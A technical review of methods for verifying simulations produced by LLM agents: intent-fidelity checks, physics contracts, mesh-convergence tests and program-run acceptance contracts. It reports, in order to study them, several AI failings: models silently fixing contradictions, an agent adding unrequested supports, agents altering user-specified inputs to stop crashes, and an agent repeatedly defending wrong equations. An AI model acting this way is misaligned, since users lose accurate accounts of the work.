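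The comparison between the two agents is also limited. Qu and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 3.6 to 16.7 points for the average gain, but each agent attempted each task only once, so the interval reflects differences between tasks and not how much a score would change on a second attempt. All the results come from one language model, and a stronger one might make fewer of the mistakes that WindPilot catches. The agents are scored against OpenFOAM simulations, so a high score doesn't show that the wind speeds match those in a real city.

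The more serious problem is that WindPilot's checks resemble the scoring. Both detect missing files, compare the reported arrays with the raw data and recompute the main result. An agent that receives a list of its errors before submission should score better on a test for the same errors. This isn't cheating, because WindPilot has no access to the hidden references and a real client could reasonably impose the same checks. Of the 101 distinct errors that WindPilot's programs found, 62 were missing or unreadable files, and only three concerned the value of a reported result.

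The mean score also rose more on the inlet and boundary tasks, where a program can check much of the work directly (from 56.5 to 75.0), than on the 16 simulations of flow around buildings (from 67.4 to 68.6). A fairer measure of WindPilot's effect on the simulations themselves would total only the points for agreement with the hidden references, over several runs of each task.

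## When a simulation solves a different problem from the one requested

In one of PhyNiKCE's tests on the NACA 0012 wing section, the agent was asked to set the wind at 10 degrees to the wing but set it at 0. Fan and colleagues give this as an example of the runs that finished but solved the wrong problem. Thin-airfoil theory, a classical approximation for slender wings in slow air, gives the lift coefficient of a symmetric section as 2πα, where α is the angle in radians. The coefficient should therefore be about 1.10 at 10 degrees (0.1745 radians) and zero at 0 degrees. An engineer would notice a wing with no lift, but might miss the error if the agent had used 8 degrees, because a coefficient of about 0.88 looks ordinary.

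Such a case breaks none of PhyNiKCE's rules, because its solver, turbulence model and boundary conditions are consistent with one another. Verification would succeed, and validation probably would too, because wind-tunnel measurements at 0 degrees also show no lift. The case lacks intent fidelity, the agreement between the problem in the files and the problem requested, and finding this mistake requires comparing the files with the request.

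*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) divides this comparison into checking a case against what the user wrote, which is a form of requirements verification, and finding out what the user meant but didn't write, which is closer to requirements validation. A program can do much of the checking if the request states the angle, but finding out what the user meant usually requires asking them.

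Yang and Wang also found that their general rules missed most faults that changed the intended problem. Their agent prepares problems for topology optimisation, in which a program decides where to put material in a mechanical part. They introduced faults one at a time into 47 correct specifications. The rules caught 145 of 148 faults of the kinds they were written to detect, such as a support that touches nothing, but only 21 of 226 faults that changed the intended problem.

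Factory simulations show the same weakness. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents made 30 silent errors, and checking that the simulation built and ran caught none of them. In half of them, the agent paused two workstations for the operator's break but didn't pause the operator, so the program counted the break as work. Eight checks on the simulation's behaviour, such as whether parts are conserved, caught 16 of the 30 errors but missed those that came from misreading the specification.

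### Reading the equations from an input file

To check intent fidelity automatically, a program has to work out what problem a file describes. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Zhenghan Song, Yulong Liu and colleagues do this for MOOSE, an open-source platform for finite-element simulation. MOOSE suits this because its users assemble the equations term by term.

One of their test requests describes a substance spreading through a square with sides of one metre. The diffusivity D is 0.1 m²/s. The left edge stays at zero concentration, 1 mole per square metre enters from the right every second, and the top and bottom are insulated. The square starts empty, and the simulation covers two seconds. The concentration c obeys

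∂c/∂t − ∇·(D∇c) = 0

The finite element method multiplies this equation by a test function ψ, integrates over the region and looks for a c that makes the total zero for every ψ. Integrating the second term by parts gives

∫ψ (∂c/∂t) dV + ∫∇ψ·(D∇c) dV − ∫ψ q dS = 0

where q is the flux entering through the boundary. In a MOOSE file, each part of the problem has its own object. MOOSE calls an object that adds a volume integral a kernel.

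| Part of the problem | Object in the MOOSE file |
|---|---|
| ∫ψ (∂c/∂t) dV | `TimeDerivative` kernel |
| ∫∇ψ·(D∇c) dV | `MatDiffusion` kernel, which reads D from a material entry |
| ∫ψ q dS on the right edge | `NeumannBC` with value 1 |
| c = 0 on the left edge | `DirichletBC` with value 0 |
| Insulated top and bottom | None, because no flux is the default |

The verifier that Song and Liu's group wrote is an ordinary program with no language model in it. It looks up each object in a table of 130 kernel types and 16 types of boundary condition, and writes what it finds as a physics contract. (This contract covers only the physics, unlike the task contracts of the urban wind tests or the acceptance contracts of the next section.) It contains:

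- the terms of the equations, each with its variable, coefficient, coupled variables, region and material properties
- the boundary conditions
- the initial conditions
- whether the problem is steady or changes with time
- the size of the region and the start and end times
- anything the program couldn't work out

A second contract states what the request requires. In the benchmark, the program derives it from an expert-written reference file. Before comparing the two contracts, the program removes differences that don't affect the problem. For example, it combines two diffusion terms with coefficients of 0.05 into one with 0.1. It then pairs the items and compares their values to within one part in a million. A check is satisfied if the items agree and violated if they differ. If the program can't recover a value or recognise an object, the check is unresolved, and the file as a whole can't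 pass.

Suppose a language model answers the request about the square with a file that uses the plain `Diffusion` kernel, whose coefficient is always 1, and takes the inflow from a table of numbers. The main checks would give the following results.

| Check | Required | In the file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-derivative term | Present | Present | Satisfied |
| Diffusion term | Present | Present | Satisfied |
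| Diffusion coefficient | 0.1 | 1 | Violated |
| Left edge | Fixed at 0 | Fixed at 0 | Satisfied |
| Right edge, type | Flux | Flux | Satisfied |
| Right edge, value | 1 | Set by a table | Unresolved |
| Time regime | Changes with time | Changes with time | Satisfied |

This file would run without errors. Even if the table contained the right inflow, the concentration at the right edge after two seconds would be about 1 mole per cubic metre instead of the correct value of about 5. The verifier reports a confirmed violation if at least one check fails.

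Song and colleagues also calculate an Intent Fidelity Score, the weighted share of checks that a file passes. A missing time derivative has a weight of 4 and a wrong coefficient only 0.7, so this file would probably score above 0.9 despite being wrong by a factor of five. The score is useful for comparing averages, but a file with a high score may still be unsafe to use.

### Testing the verifier

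A verifier like this could fail by rejecting harmless differences in style or by missing real changes. Song and colleagues tested for both by altering their 220 reference files. They made 962 harmless rewrites, such as renaming a variable, reordering blocks or splitting a term in two, and the verifier's verdict never changed. A simpler program that compared objects and values directly would have flagged 742 of them. They also made 1,313 changes to the physics, such as doubling a coefficient or deleting a term, and the verifier accepted none. It flagged 1,286 as violations, marked nine as unresolved and could not reconstruct an equation for the other 18.

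When a sample of the files was run in MOOSE, all 77 rewritten files gave the same solution as before. Of the 80 altered files whose solutions could be compared, 75 gave a different one.

Most of the rewrites are of kinds the verifier was designed to ignore, so its perfect result on them is only limited evidence that it can handle others. Language models can restate a problem in ways the design didn't anticipate. One model turned an elastic bar into an equivalent diffusion problem, and the verifier wrongly reported a violation. It also flags a change of units or a mirrored geometry. The references can be wrong too. Song and colleagues had to correct the sign of 38 reaction terms in 34 of the expert files, so even people who know MOOSE make these mistakes.

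### How often the models solved another problem

The benchmark, MooseBench, has 220 requests in seven families of problems. Nearly half concern heat conduction, and 50 concern flow through porous material. None of the families covers the ordinary fluid flow that most OpenFOAM agents simulate. The requests describe the physics in an engineer's terms, without naming MOOSE objects.

The first version of the study, from May 2026, tested three models, each of which wrote one file per request without feedback. A file counted as runnable if MOOSE exited normally, started solving before the first error, or reported no error within two seconds. The revised version adds newer models, which wrote their own physics contract before writing the file.

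| Model | All checks satisfied | Only unresolved checks | Confirmed violation | Runnable, of 220 | Violations as a share of runnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From the request alone* | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 | 27 | 59 | 145 | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 13 | 66 | 112 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 6 | 55 | 91 | 60% |
| *With the model's own contract* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 39 | 18 | 75 | 132 | 57% |
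| GPT-6 Luna | 29 | 8 | 73 | 110 | 66% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 37 | 9 | 97 | 143 | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 75 | 18 | 40 | 133 | 30% |

Between 41 and 60 per cent of the original three models' runnable files described a different problem from the one requested. The range was 39 to 56 per cent for files that ran to completion, so the loose definition of "runnable" hardly affects the result. Writing a contract first made little difference to GPT-5.4's rate. GPT-6 Sol wrote more runnable files than GPT-5.4, but a larger share of them were wrong. GPT-6.1 Terra did much better, and the study doesn't explain why.

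These rates probably overstate how often a current agent would go wrong. The OpenAI models in the lower half of the table and GPT-5.4 in the upper half ran with reasoning effort set to "none", so they wrote each file without working through the problem first. They also had no tutorials to copy from and only one attempt. In Yang and Wang's tests, working from text alone with high reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol handled 37 of 50 requests correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 handled 42. Their problems are different and simpler in some respects, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Repeating MooseBench with reasoning switched on would show whether its rates are too high for current agents.

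A violation matters only if it changes the answer. Song and colleagues therefore solved the original three models' files for 98 of the requests and compared the results with the reference solutions. They could compare 63 files with a confirmed violation, and 56 of those were more than 1 per cent off. Of 48 files that satisfied every check, six were. The typical violating file was wrong by nearly twice the size of the solution itself. (A field of zeros would be wrong by exactly its size.)

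Two of the six exceptions show why intent fidelity can't replace verification. Their equations, coefficients and boundary conditions were right, but their solutions differed from the reference solutions by about 100 per cent. The substance in these problems reacts within a layer about 0.3 millimetres thick, and the meshes were far too coarse to capture it. The reference meshes were also too coarse, so the reference solutions were inaccurate too.

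A file can also describe the right problem but fail to run. In tests of *MOOSEnger* (2026), another MOOSE agent, all ten generated files matched the requested problem, but only eight ran and were accurate enough. One of the failures was a Navier–Stokes case that had the requested variables, forces and boundary conditions but used a boundary object that couldn't accept a formula.

### Why feedback depends on the specification

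The verifier's findings could help a repair loop correct mistakes that don't stop the run, such as a diffusion coefficient set to 1 instead of 0.1. But in practice the agent has no expert file that gives the correct value. It has to extract the specification from the request, usually with the same language model that writes the simulation file.

Song and colleagues tested this with seven models. Each model extracted a contract, wrote a file and had one chance to repair the file. They repeated the repair from the same starting file with three kinds of feedback: an instruction to check the file against the request and the contract, the log from MOOSE, and the verifier's comparison of the file with the model's own contract. They scored the repaired files against the expert references. The table gives the average fidelity score before repair and the change after repair for the five OpenAI models.

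| Model | Before repair | Self-check | MOOSE log | Verifier's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.811 | +0.004 | +0.008 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.620 | +0.005 | +0.017 | −0.013 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.759 | +0.004 | +0.016 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.798 | +0.018 | +0.007 | +0.042 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.793 | +0.021 | −0.019 | +0.004 |

Three of the five models did worse when given the verifier's report. The other two, from the Qwen3 family, improved with every kind of feedback, but they started from very low scores and rarely wrote a file that ran.

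The diffusion example shows how accurate feedback can do harm. Suppose the model writes the correct 0.1 in the file but puts 1 in its contract. The verifier then reports the correct value as a violation, and the model changes it to 1. GPT-5.4 mini's score fell in 35 cases after it received the verifier's report, and 28 of them followed this pattern. The pattern almost never occurred with the self-check, presumably because the model could look at the request again and leave the file alone. Counting finished runs would not have revealed the harm, because GPT-5.4 produced 143 runnable files after the verifier's report and 138 after the self-check, even though the fidelity score was lower after the verifier's report.

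To confirm the cause, Song and colleagues corrected the errors in the contracts step by step and repeated the repairs. GPT-5.4's average scores changed as follows.

| Contract errors corrected | None | A third | Two thirds | All that could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.826 |
| Verifier's report | 0.778 | 0.818 | 0.843 | 0.864 |

Both kinds of repair used the same corrected contract, but the model used it much more effectively when a program did the comparison. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna showed the same pattern. When the verifier used the full expert reference, its report worked better than the self-check for all four models tested, including GPT-6 Sol.

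This is good evidence that checking works and that extracting the specification is the weak point. Choosing a model with better average accuracy is unlikely to fix that weakness. GPT-5.4 extracted the most accurate contracts of the seven models and was still among those the verifier's report harmed most. If a model misreads the request in the same way twice, the contract and the file agree, so the verifier finds no mismatch. The most direct remedy is for the user to read the contract before the agent writes the file. A page of physical conditions is much easier to check than a directory of solver settings, although the user still has to know what the conditions should be.

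### What carries over to OpenFOAM

An OpenFOAM case names a solver such as `simpleFoam`, and the terms of the equations are in that program's source code, not in the case. Song and colleagues therefore say OpenFOAM would need a different target for the comparison, but they don't build one.

Much of the method should still carry over, because relatively few of the faulty MOOSE files had missing or extra terms. The original three models produced 180 runnable files with violations. Of these, 104 had a wrong coefficient, 83 had a wrong boundary condition, and only 30 had a wrong, missing or extra term. A program can read coefficients and boundary conditions directly from an OpenFOAM case. Checking the equations would require a table of what each solver assumes, written once by someone who knows the solvers.

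| Part of the physics contract | Where to find it in an OpenFOAM case |
|---|---|
| Equations | The solver's name in `controlDict`, looked up in the table, and the turbulence model in `turbulenceProperties` |
| Coefficients | `transportProperties` or its equivalent |
| Boundary and initial conditions | The field files in `0` |
| Steady or changing with time | The solver and the time scheme in `fvSchemes` |
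| Region and duration | The mesh and `controlDict` |

A wrong wind angle would be simple to detect from the velocity in `0/U`. In the OpenFOAM documentation's wing case, the velocity for 10 degrees is (50.6994, 0, 8.9397). Dividing the third number by the first gives 0.1763, the tangent of 10 degrees. The faulty case would give 0. Fan and colleagues instead propose a module that compares the finished flow with theory or known results. Unlike that comparison, reading the angle from `0/U` needs no simulation and works even when nobody knows what the flow should look like.

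However, the same check would reject a correct case in which the user had tilted the wing in the mesh and left the wind horizontal. A reliable version would have to measure the wing's angle too. Other parts of a case would often remain unresolved, because users can add source terms through an optional file, `fvOptions`, and a boundary condition such as `codedFixedValue` can contain arbitrary C++ code. Reporting these parts as unresolved is safer than guessing, but if most realistic cases contain a few, a person will have to review most cases.

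Some checks have to combine information from several files. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) gives an example of an OpenFOAM case that a check should reject. The case simulates a cold plate, a device that cools electronics, at a Reynolds number of about 1,188. Flow at that value is laminar, meaning smooth and free of turbulent eddies, but the case uses the k–ε turbulence model. To find the mismatch, a program has to calculate the Reynolds number from the speed, viscosity and channel width, then check whether the turbulence model suits that value.

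A physics contract also leaves out choices that affect the reported number. *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD* (2026) lists the mapping of boundary names to surfaces and the definitions used in post-processing among the decisions that affect a result. Post-processing definitions include the directions for measuring lift and drag, which have to rotate with the flow direction. For OpenFOAM, the contract should therefore cover the requested quantities as well as the equations.

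The simulation files still need to be compared with the user's request during repairs, because changing the problem is often the easiest way to stop a crash. For example, an agent can usually stabilise a difficult flow by lowering the inlet speed. Shi and Zhang prompt their coding agents not to change anything the user specified, such as the domain size, velocity or temperature. This rule is sensible, but it works only if the model follows it. A program could enforce it by recording the requested values and comparing them with the files after every edit.

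### What to do with an ambiguous request

All of this assumes that the request fully specifies the problem, but many requests don't. For example, the request in MetaOpenFOAM's tests for the flow in a box with a sliding lid gave no size or viscosity, so the Reynolds number could be almost anything.

Language models are poor at noticing missing information in fluid-mechanics requests. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed information from complete scientific requests and let five models question a simulated user, a language model that knew the full request. The best model recovered all the missing information in only 29.8 per cent of fluid-mechanics cases. (The abstract gives 52.7 per cent for fluid mechanics, but according to the discussion that was GPT-5.2's rate across all four fields.) Solver and numerical choices were among the details the models recovered least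 often. The test is strict, because a request can have up to ten gaps and missing one fails the whole case. Newer models may do better.

Models also corrected contradictions without mentioning them. On average, they reached the right specification without raising every problem with the user in 14.7 per cent of the contradictory requests. Silent corrections are convenient when they are right, but the user can't tell them from wrong ones and never learns that the request contained a contradiction.

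Yang and Wang's experiment shows the benefits and drawbacks of asking the user for missing information. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol 50 requests, including seven that lacked a necessary fact and three that it should have refused because they had no valid solution.

| Set-up | Right outcome, of 50 | Wrong specification delivered as finished | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37 | 1 | None |
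| Geometry tools, no questions | 44 | 6 | None |
| Geometry tools and questions | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Questions only about values marked as assumed | 47 | 3 | 6 |

The tools increased both the number of correct outcomes and the number of wrong specifications that looked finished. With text only, most failures were visible because the model produced an invalid file or refused. The tools fixed the invalid files, and the instructions told the model to assume missing facts. All six wrong specifications passed every rule. Five contained a bad guess about a missing fact, and in the sixth the model added supports nobody had requested.

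Asking questions eliminated these errors, but 45 of the 59 questions were about requests that were already complete. The answers also came from a program with access to the reference solution, which supplied the missing facts even when none of the agent's suggested options was right. A real engineer would be less patient and sometimes unsure, so an ordinary user would probably not get the same perfect score. Claude Opus 5.5 asked only seven questions and delivered four wrong specifications. Two of those came from mixing units, which the agent didn't ask about because it hadn't detected the problem.

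A reasonable policy is for the agent to ask about a missing input when plausible values would change the result the user wants. For a wing in slow air at a given Reynolds number, the lift coefficient doesn't depend on the chord, so the agent can assume one metre and say so. If the user wants the lift in newtons, the chord matters and the agent should ask. It should also ask if a small chord would require an air speed close to the speed of sound. If the effect of an input is unclear, the agent could run two coarse simulations with different values and see whether the result changes.

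An agent should record whatever it assumes. In *CFD Forge* (2026), the language model leaves blank any quantity the request doesn't state. The program fills the blanks with defaults for that type of flow and labels each value as stated or inferred. For a request to simulate air flowing over a step at twice the speed of sound, it labelled only the Mach number and the step's height and position as stated. The GEOS system that Taverniers and colleagues built for underground flow never silently replaces a requested value. When it recognises a gap, it either applies a default and logs the reason or stops to request clarification. But its log omits the values that most need review, which are those the language model supplied while writing the file.

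Users can't find the mistakes from labels alone. When Yang and Wang had the agent label the source of each value, the labels covered all eight wrong specifications in that test, but also most of the right ones. A user who receives forty inferred values, with no indication of which ones affect the result, will probably approve them all.

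## Deciding whether a finished run is acceptable

A case can match the request exactly and still give an unreliable answer, for example because the mesh is too coarse or the run ended before the flow settled. Engineers check for both problems before they accept a result, and much of that checking is arithmetic that a program can do. Developers of autonomous systems disagree about whether a program with fixed limits or a language model should then decide if the result is acceptable.

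### Estimating the error from the mesh

The error in a computed quantity such as drag usually shrinks in a regular way as the cells get smaller. If f is the computed value and h is the cell size, then on a fine enough mesh

f ≈ f₀ + Chᵖ

where f₀ is the value that an infinitely fine mesh would give, C is a constant and p is the order of convergence. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* explains how to find the unknowns by running the same case on three meshes. Call the results on the fine, medium and coarse meshes f₁, f₂ and f₃, and let the cells grow by a factor r from each mesh to the next. Subtracting the equations in pairs removes f₀, and dividing the two differences removes C, which leaves

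p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

Suppose the drag coefficient of some body is 0.3200 on the coarse mesh, 0.3080 on the medium one and 0.3050 on the fine one, and the cell size halves each time. The differences are 0.0120 and 0.0030. Their ratio is 4, so p = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, which is what second-order schemes should give. We can then estimate the drag on an infinitely fine mesh, a step called Richardson extrapolation:

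f₀ ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1) = 0.3050 − 0.0030/3 = 0.3040

Engineers often report the fine-mesh value with an error band around it. The usual choice is the grid convergence index (GCI), which Patrick Roache proposed:

GCI = Fₛ × |(f₁ − f₂)/f₁| / (rᵖ − 1) = 1.25 × 0.00984/3 ≈ 0.41%

Fₛ is a safety factor, for which Roache recommends 1.25 with three or more meshes and 3 with only two. The drag is therefore 0.3050 ± 0.41 per cent, or roughly 0.3038 to 0.3062. *On the quantification of discretization uncertainty* (2021) stresses that this band is centred on the fine-mesh value rather than the extrapolated one, although here it contains both.

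The NPARC Alliance advises against the common practice of looking only at the percentage change between two meshes, because anyone can make that change small by refining the mesh very little. For example, making the cells of the coarse mesh above smaller by a factor of 1.1 lowers the drag from 0.3200 to about 0.3172. That is a change of 0.9 per cent, but the original value is 5 per cent too high.

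At least one automated system uses a mesh check that can miss large errors. *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans flow studies, runs them through Foam-Agent and drafts a paper about the results. The agent compares each baseline mesh with one refined by about 10 per cent near walls and 5 per cent elsewhere, and flags a quantity for the full calculation only if it changes by more than 5 per cent. With a second-order method and a refinement factor of 1.1, a change just under 5 per cent can mean an error of nearly 24 per cent on the finer mesh.

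The three results don't always fit the formula. If they go up and then down, the logarithm has no real value. If the changes get larger, p is negative, and the formula in the note *uncertainty summary* keeps the sign so that users can see this. The changes got larger in *Surface-access limitation in catalytic porous monoliths* (2026), which simulates a chemical reaction in a porous material. One computed conversion, the share of the chemical that reacts, changed by 0.0009 between the coarse and medium meshes and by 0.0037 between the medium and fine ones. The researchers still calculated the index, with an assumed order of 1, but treated it only as a rough indicator. A program should probably return "inconclusive" in this case.

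A common follow-up check is also weaker than it looks. If the meshes are fine enough for the formula to hold, the index for the two coarser meshes should be rᵖ times the index for the two finer ones. In the drag example the values are 1.62 per cent and 4 × 0.41 = 1.64 per cent, a ratio of 0.99. But when p comes from the same three results, this ratio always equals f₁/f₂, here 0.3050/0.3080, so an agent will pass the check whenever the results from the two finer meshes are close. The agent learns more by comparing p with the order that the schemes should give, or by running a fourth mesh.

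The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. In three dimensions, halving the cell size means eight times as many cells, and a flow that changes with time usually needs twice as many time steps as well.

### Whether the flow has settled

In many flows the forces never stop fluctuating, and the engineer wants their average. The early part of the run mostly reflects the arbitrary values it started from. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (Scandurra, Alexias and de Villiers, 2025) reports that engineers typically judge by eye where the start-up ends, or discard a fixed share of the samples, such as the first 10 or 20 per cent. Both methods can leave start-up data in the average or discard usable samples.

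Their program works backwards from the end of the run. For each possible starting point, it calculates the standard error of the mean of all samples from there to the end, which is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples. Moving the starting point back through settled flow lowers the standard error by adding samples, but moving it into the start-up period raises the error because those samples are far from the rest. The program discards everything before the starting point with the lowest standard error. It repeats the search on smoothed versions of the data to avoid choosing a random dip.

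The remaining samples are not independent, since the flow barely changes from one time step to the next. Scandurra and colleagues therefore replace the number of samples N with an effective number:

N_eff = N / (1 + 2 Σ [(N − k)/N] ρₖ)

Here ρₖ is the correlation between samples k steps apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Suppose a run produces 10,000 drag values with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the values were independent, the mean would be accurate to about ±0.0002 at 95 per cent confidence. If they are equivalent to only 100 independent values, the uncertainty rises to ±0.002, which is about 0.65 per cent of a drag of 0.3050 and larger than the mesh error in the example above. An uncertainty that large would also make the mesh study unreliable, because the medium and fine results differ by only 0.003.

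Finally, the program fits a straight line to the samples and requires the total drift over them to be below the user's tolerance. *On the convergence of statistics in simulations of stationary turbulent flows* (2021) describes a simpler way to estimate the error, which is to divide the run into windows and see how much their means differ. The windows must be long enough to be nearly independent and numerous enough to give a reliable spread, so a short run may not allow both.

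These tests concern the mean. An oscillation can keep growing around a constant mean, and a trend line through it will stay flat.

### Counting the mass that stays inside

In a steady flow, as much mass must leave as enters. Checking this balance can reveal that a run is unfinished even when its results look right by other measures. *CFD Forge*, the system that labels each input as stated or inferred, simulated a nozzle that accelerates gas past the speed of sound. After 1 millisecond, exit conditions were within 0.7 per cent of a simple theory's predictions, but the mass flows were out of balance by 1.35 per cent and the flow was still drifting. The program let the run continue to 6 milliseconds, when it passed. A settled run of the same nozzle differs from the theory by up to 1.8 per cent, so anyone who judged by the theory alone would have preferred the unfinished result.

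When the flow changes with time, the check has to include the mass stored in the region. In CFD Forge's second type of flow, air moves down a channel at twice the speed of sound towards a step that blocks a fifth of the channel's height. A shock forms ahead of the step. The slower gas behind the shock would need about 82 per cent of the height to get through, but only 80 per cent is open, so gas accumulates and pushes the shock upstream. At the end of the run, 16 per cent less mass was leaving than entering, so a check for equal flows would have rejected a correct simulation.

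The program instead calculates, at every time step,

R = (Mⁿ − Mⁿ⁻¹)/Δt + Φ

where Mⁿ is the total mass in the channel after step n, Δt is the length of the step and Φ is the net outflow. R should be zero. Relative to the larger of the inlet and outlet flows, it never exceeded 6 parts in 100 billion.

A mass budget that closes this precisely is weak evidence of accuracy. The finite volume method passes mass from cell to cell without losing any, so the budget closes even on a very coarse mesh. The test does detect bookkeeping errors, such as a missing boundary or a faulty restart.

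### Acceptance contracts in CFD Forge

In *CFD Forge* (October 2026), a program runs these checks, and the language model has no role in the verdict. Each family of flows has an acceptance contract, which specifies the permitted geometry and operating range, the physical model, the type of boundary conditions, the quantities to measure and the limits they must meet. The nozzle contract has 20 checks, and the step contract has 17, plus three that test whether pressure, density and temperature rise across the shock.

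| Verdict | When the program returns it |
|---|---|
| Accept | Every check passes, and there is a limit for everything the request depends on |
| Correct and rerun | The solution is sound but incomplete, and an approved correction is available |
| Reject | The solution breaks a limit, or is still unsettled when no correction remains |
| Inconclusive | The evidence is insufficient, a needed correction lacks approval, or a limit is missing |

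The language model turns the request into a specification, reads the evidence after each run and proposes one action from a closed list. For the step family, the options are to accept the result, continue the run, extend its end time, shorten the time steps, refine the mesh, rebuild the case, ask for clarification, declare the request unsupported or stop safely. A program checks the proposal before anything happens, and the corrected run has to meet the same limits. The model doesn't see theoretical answers before making its diagnosis.

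The developers recorded 19 sessions, which amount to 16 runs because they resumed one run several times. The program accepted 11 runs, rejected two and found one inconclusive. The other two ended before the system had carried out an approved correction. The program also refused three of the model's 28 recorded proposals. Two were attempts to run for longer, one by the wrong kind of action and the other after the permitted attempts had run out. The third followed a request to find out whether a result at three times the speed of sound depended on the mesh. The model refined the mesh from 4,032 to 16,128 cells, both solutions passed their checks, and the model proposed acceptance. But nobody had set a limit on how much the two solutions could differ, so the program found the run inconclusive.

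All 19 sessions took place while the developers were still building the system, and they set aside no requests for a final test. One of the two rejections was wrong because the program had mistaken an ordinary line in OpenFOAM's start-up message for a fatal error. The model, which had been instructed to treat the checks as authoritative, proposed to stop.

The contracts also have gaps. In the other rejected run, the shock had moved so close to the inlet that the program couldn't measure it. When the developers placed the same step further downstream, the program accepted the run. The same estimate predicts that the shock will move upstream there too, but it had further to travel and hadn't reached the inlet when the run ended. Since the step contract doesn't require a settled flow, accepting a step run means only that the solution was healthy at the chosen end time.

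The nozzle contract does little to catch mesh error. The developers ran the nozzle on four meshes beforehand and required the last refinement to change each result by less than 0.5 per cent. From the coarsest mesh to the finest, the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) at the throat was 1.029, 1.043, 1.051 and 1.056, and the last change was 0.41 per cent. Plotted against cell size, these values lie almost on a straight line, so the error shrinks only in proportion to cell size (first order). Extending the line to zero cell size gives about 1.073. By that estimate, the value from the finest mesh is about 1.6 per cent too low, and the value from the coarsest, which the agent uses, is about 4 per cent too low. The contract accepts any throat Mach number between 0.9 and 1.1, so it can't detect these errors.

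### A cube with settled drag and growing side forces

The developers also simulated turbulent flow past a cube on the floor of a channel, outside the agent's loop. The solver finished without errors, inflow matched outflow, and the pictures looked plausible. Over the last quarter of the run, the drag coefficient averaged 1.412 and drifted by only 0.075 per cent.

The sideways force oscillated around zero and was still growing. Its average size rose from 0.00183 in the first half of that period to 0.00385 in the second, a ratio of 2.10. The limit was 1.25, so the program rejected the run. The developers set that limit after they had the data, but any limit below 2.10 would have led to the same rejection.

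The side force was still only about half a per cent of the drag, which may be why the drag looked settled. If the oscillation became large enough to alter the wake, the mean drag could change too. Someone who needs a rough drag value might reasonably accept the run, but it is not suitable for estimating side loads.

The developers gave the language model the evidence three times in identical form, without the limit. Two replies described the flow as still developing, and the third diagnosed a numerical instability, although the solver's records showed no sign of one. None of the replies proposed acceptance, but the model had been instructed to look at every component of the force.

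### Replaying 36 recorded states

The developers replayed 36 states to compare the model's judgement with the program's. Sixteen came from real runs, and 18 were copies of an accepted step run with one diagnostic altered, for example a negative minimum value or a record that the solver hadn't finished. The last two reproduced old bugs in the checks that made sound runs look faulty. The developers queried the model three to five times per state, and the table gives the number of correct decisions.

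| Who decides | Real runs | Planted faults | Faulty checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule, with no language model | 16 of 16 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 |
| The full system | 79 of 79 | 53 of 53 | 0 of 10 |
| The model, given the check results | 74 of 79 | 53 of 53 | 0 of 10 |
| The model, without the check results | 72 of 79 | 3 of 53 | 5 of 10 |

Five of the 18 planted faults changed only information that the model working alone never received. Of the 13 it could have detected, it accepted 12 in all three repeats, while the full system accepted none. The model usually reasoned that the run had reached its target time, even when the evidence recorded that the solver hadn't completed.

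The model did poorly, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is small and fast, and a stronger model might detect more faults. The two set-ups also had different instructions and different lists of possible answers, so the missing check results may not explain the whole difference. The test was hard because each planted fault altered only one diagnostic, while a real failure would often affect more than one. The rest of the record looked healthy, so most of the evidence still supported acceptance.

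The fixed rule was bound to do as well as the full system, because both end with the same program and the developers used the contract's verdicts as the correct answers for the real runs. The test therefore measures agreement with the contract, not whether the contract is right. The benefit came from calculating the checks and using their results, and the test gives no evidence that the program also needed the power to overrule the model. Once the model was given the check results, it accepted no faulty state, even when its answer was final.

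The model's usefulness lies elsewhere, in interpreting requests, building new cases and suggesting corrections. The replay didn't test any of those.

In the last column, the methods that relied on a faulty check made the wrong decision. One bug miscalculated the mass balance across a restart, so the fixed rule and the full system stopped a run that only needed more time. The model working alone had not been given the faulty result and correctly requested more time. These errors only ended a good run early, but a bug in a check could just as easily cause a bad run to be accepted.

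### An agent that defended the wrong equations

A language model can also make a wrong result harder to reject, by explaining it. Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, followed a researcher with a background in electrical engineering and no training in fluid mechanics. With coding agents, the researcher built a MOOSE simulation of graphene growth, in which methane flows through a hot tube and leaves a layer of carbon on copper foil. The covered fraction of the foil, θ, follows

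dθ/dt = (J_dep − J_etch)/Γ

where J_dep is the rate at which carbon settles, J_etch is the rate at which hydrogen removes it, and Γ is the amount of carbon in a full layer. J_dep has to contain a factor of (1 − θ), or a power of it, because growth slows as the bare copper runs out.

Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind one of the agents, left this factor out. A later version included it but inverted the gas density formula. The simulated foil was 98.5 per cent covered after half a second, about 200 times too fast by Chiang and He's estimate. The run still converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was almost perfect.

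When the researcher questioned the result, the agent defended it with the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which the flow supplies material. Challenged a second time, the agent gave a more detailed version of the same argument, and the third time it framed the argument differently but reached the same conclusion. It had used this explanation for three versions of the model, each with different mistakes, so the explanation was not evidence that any of them was correct. The researcher found the errors by checking the equations by hand.

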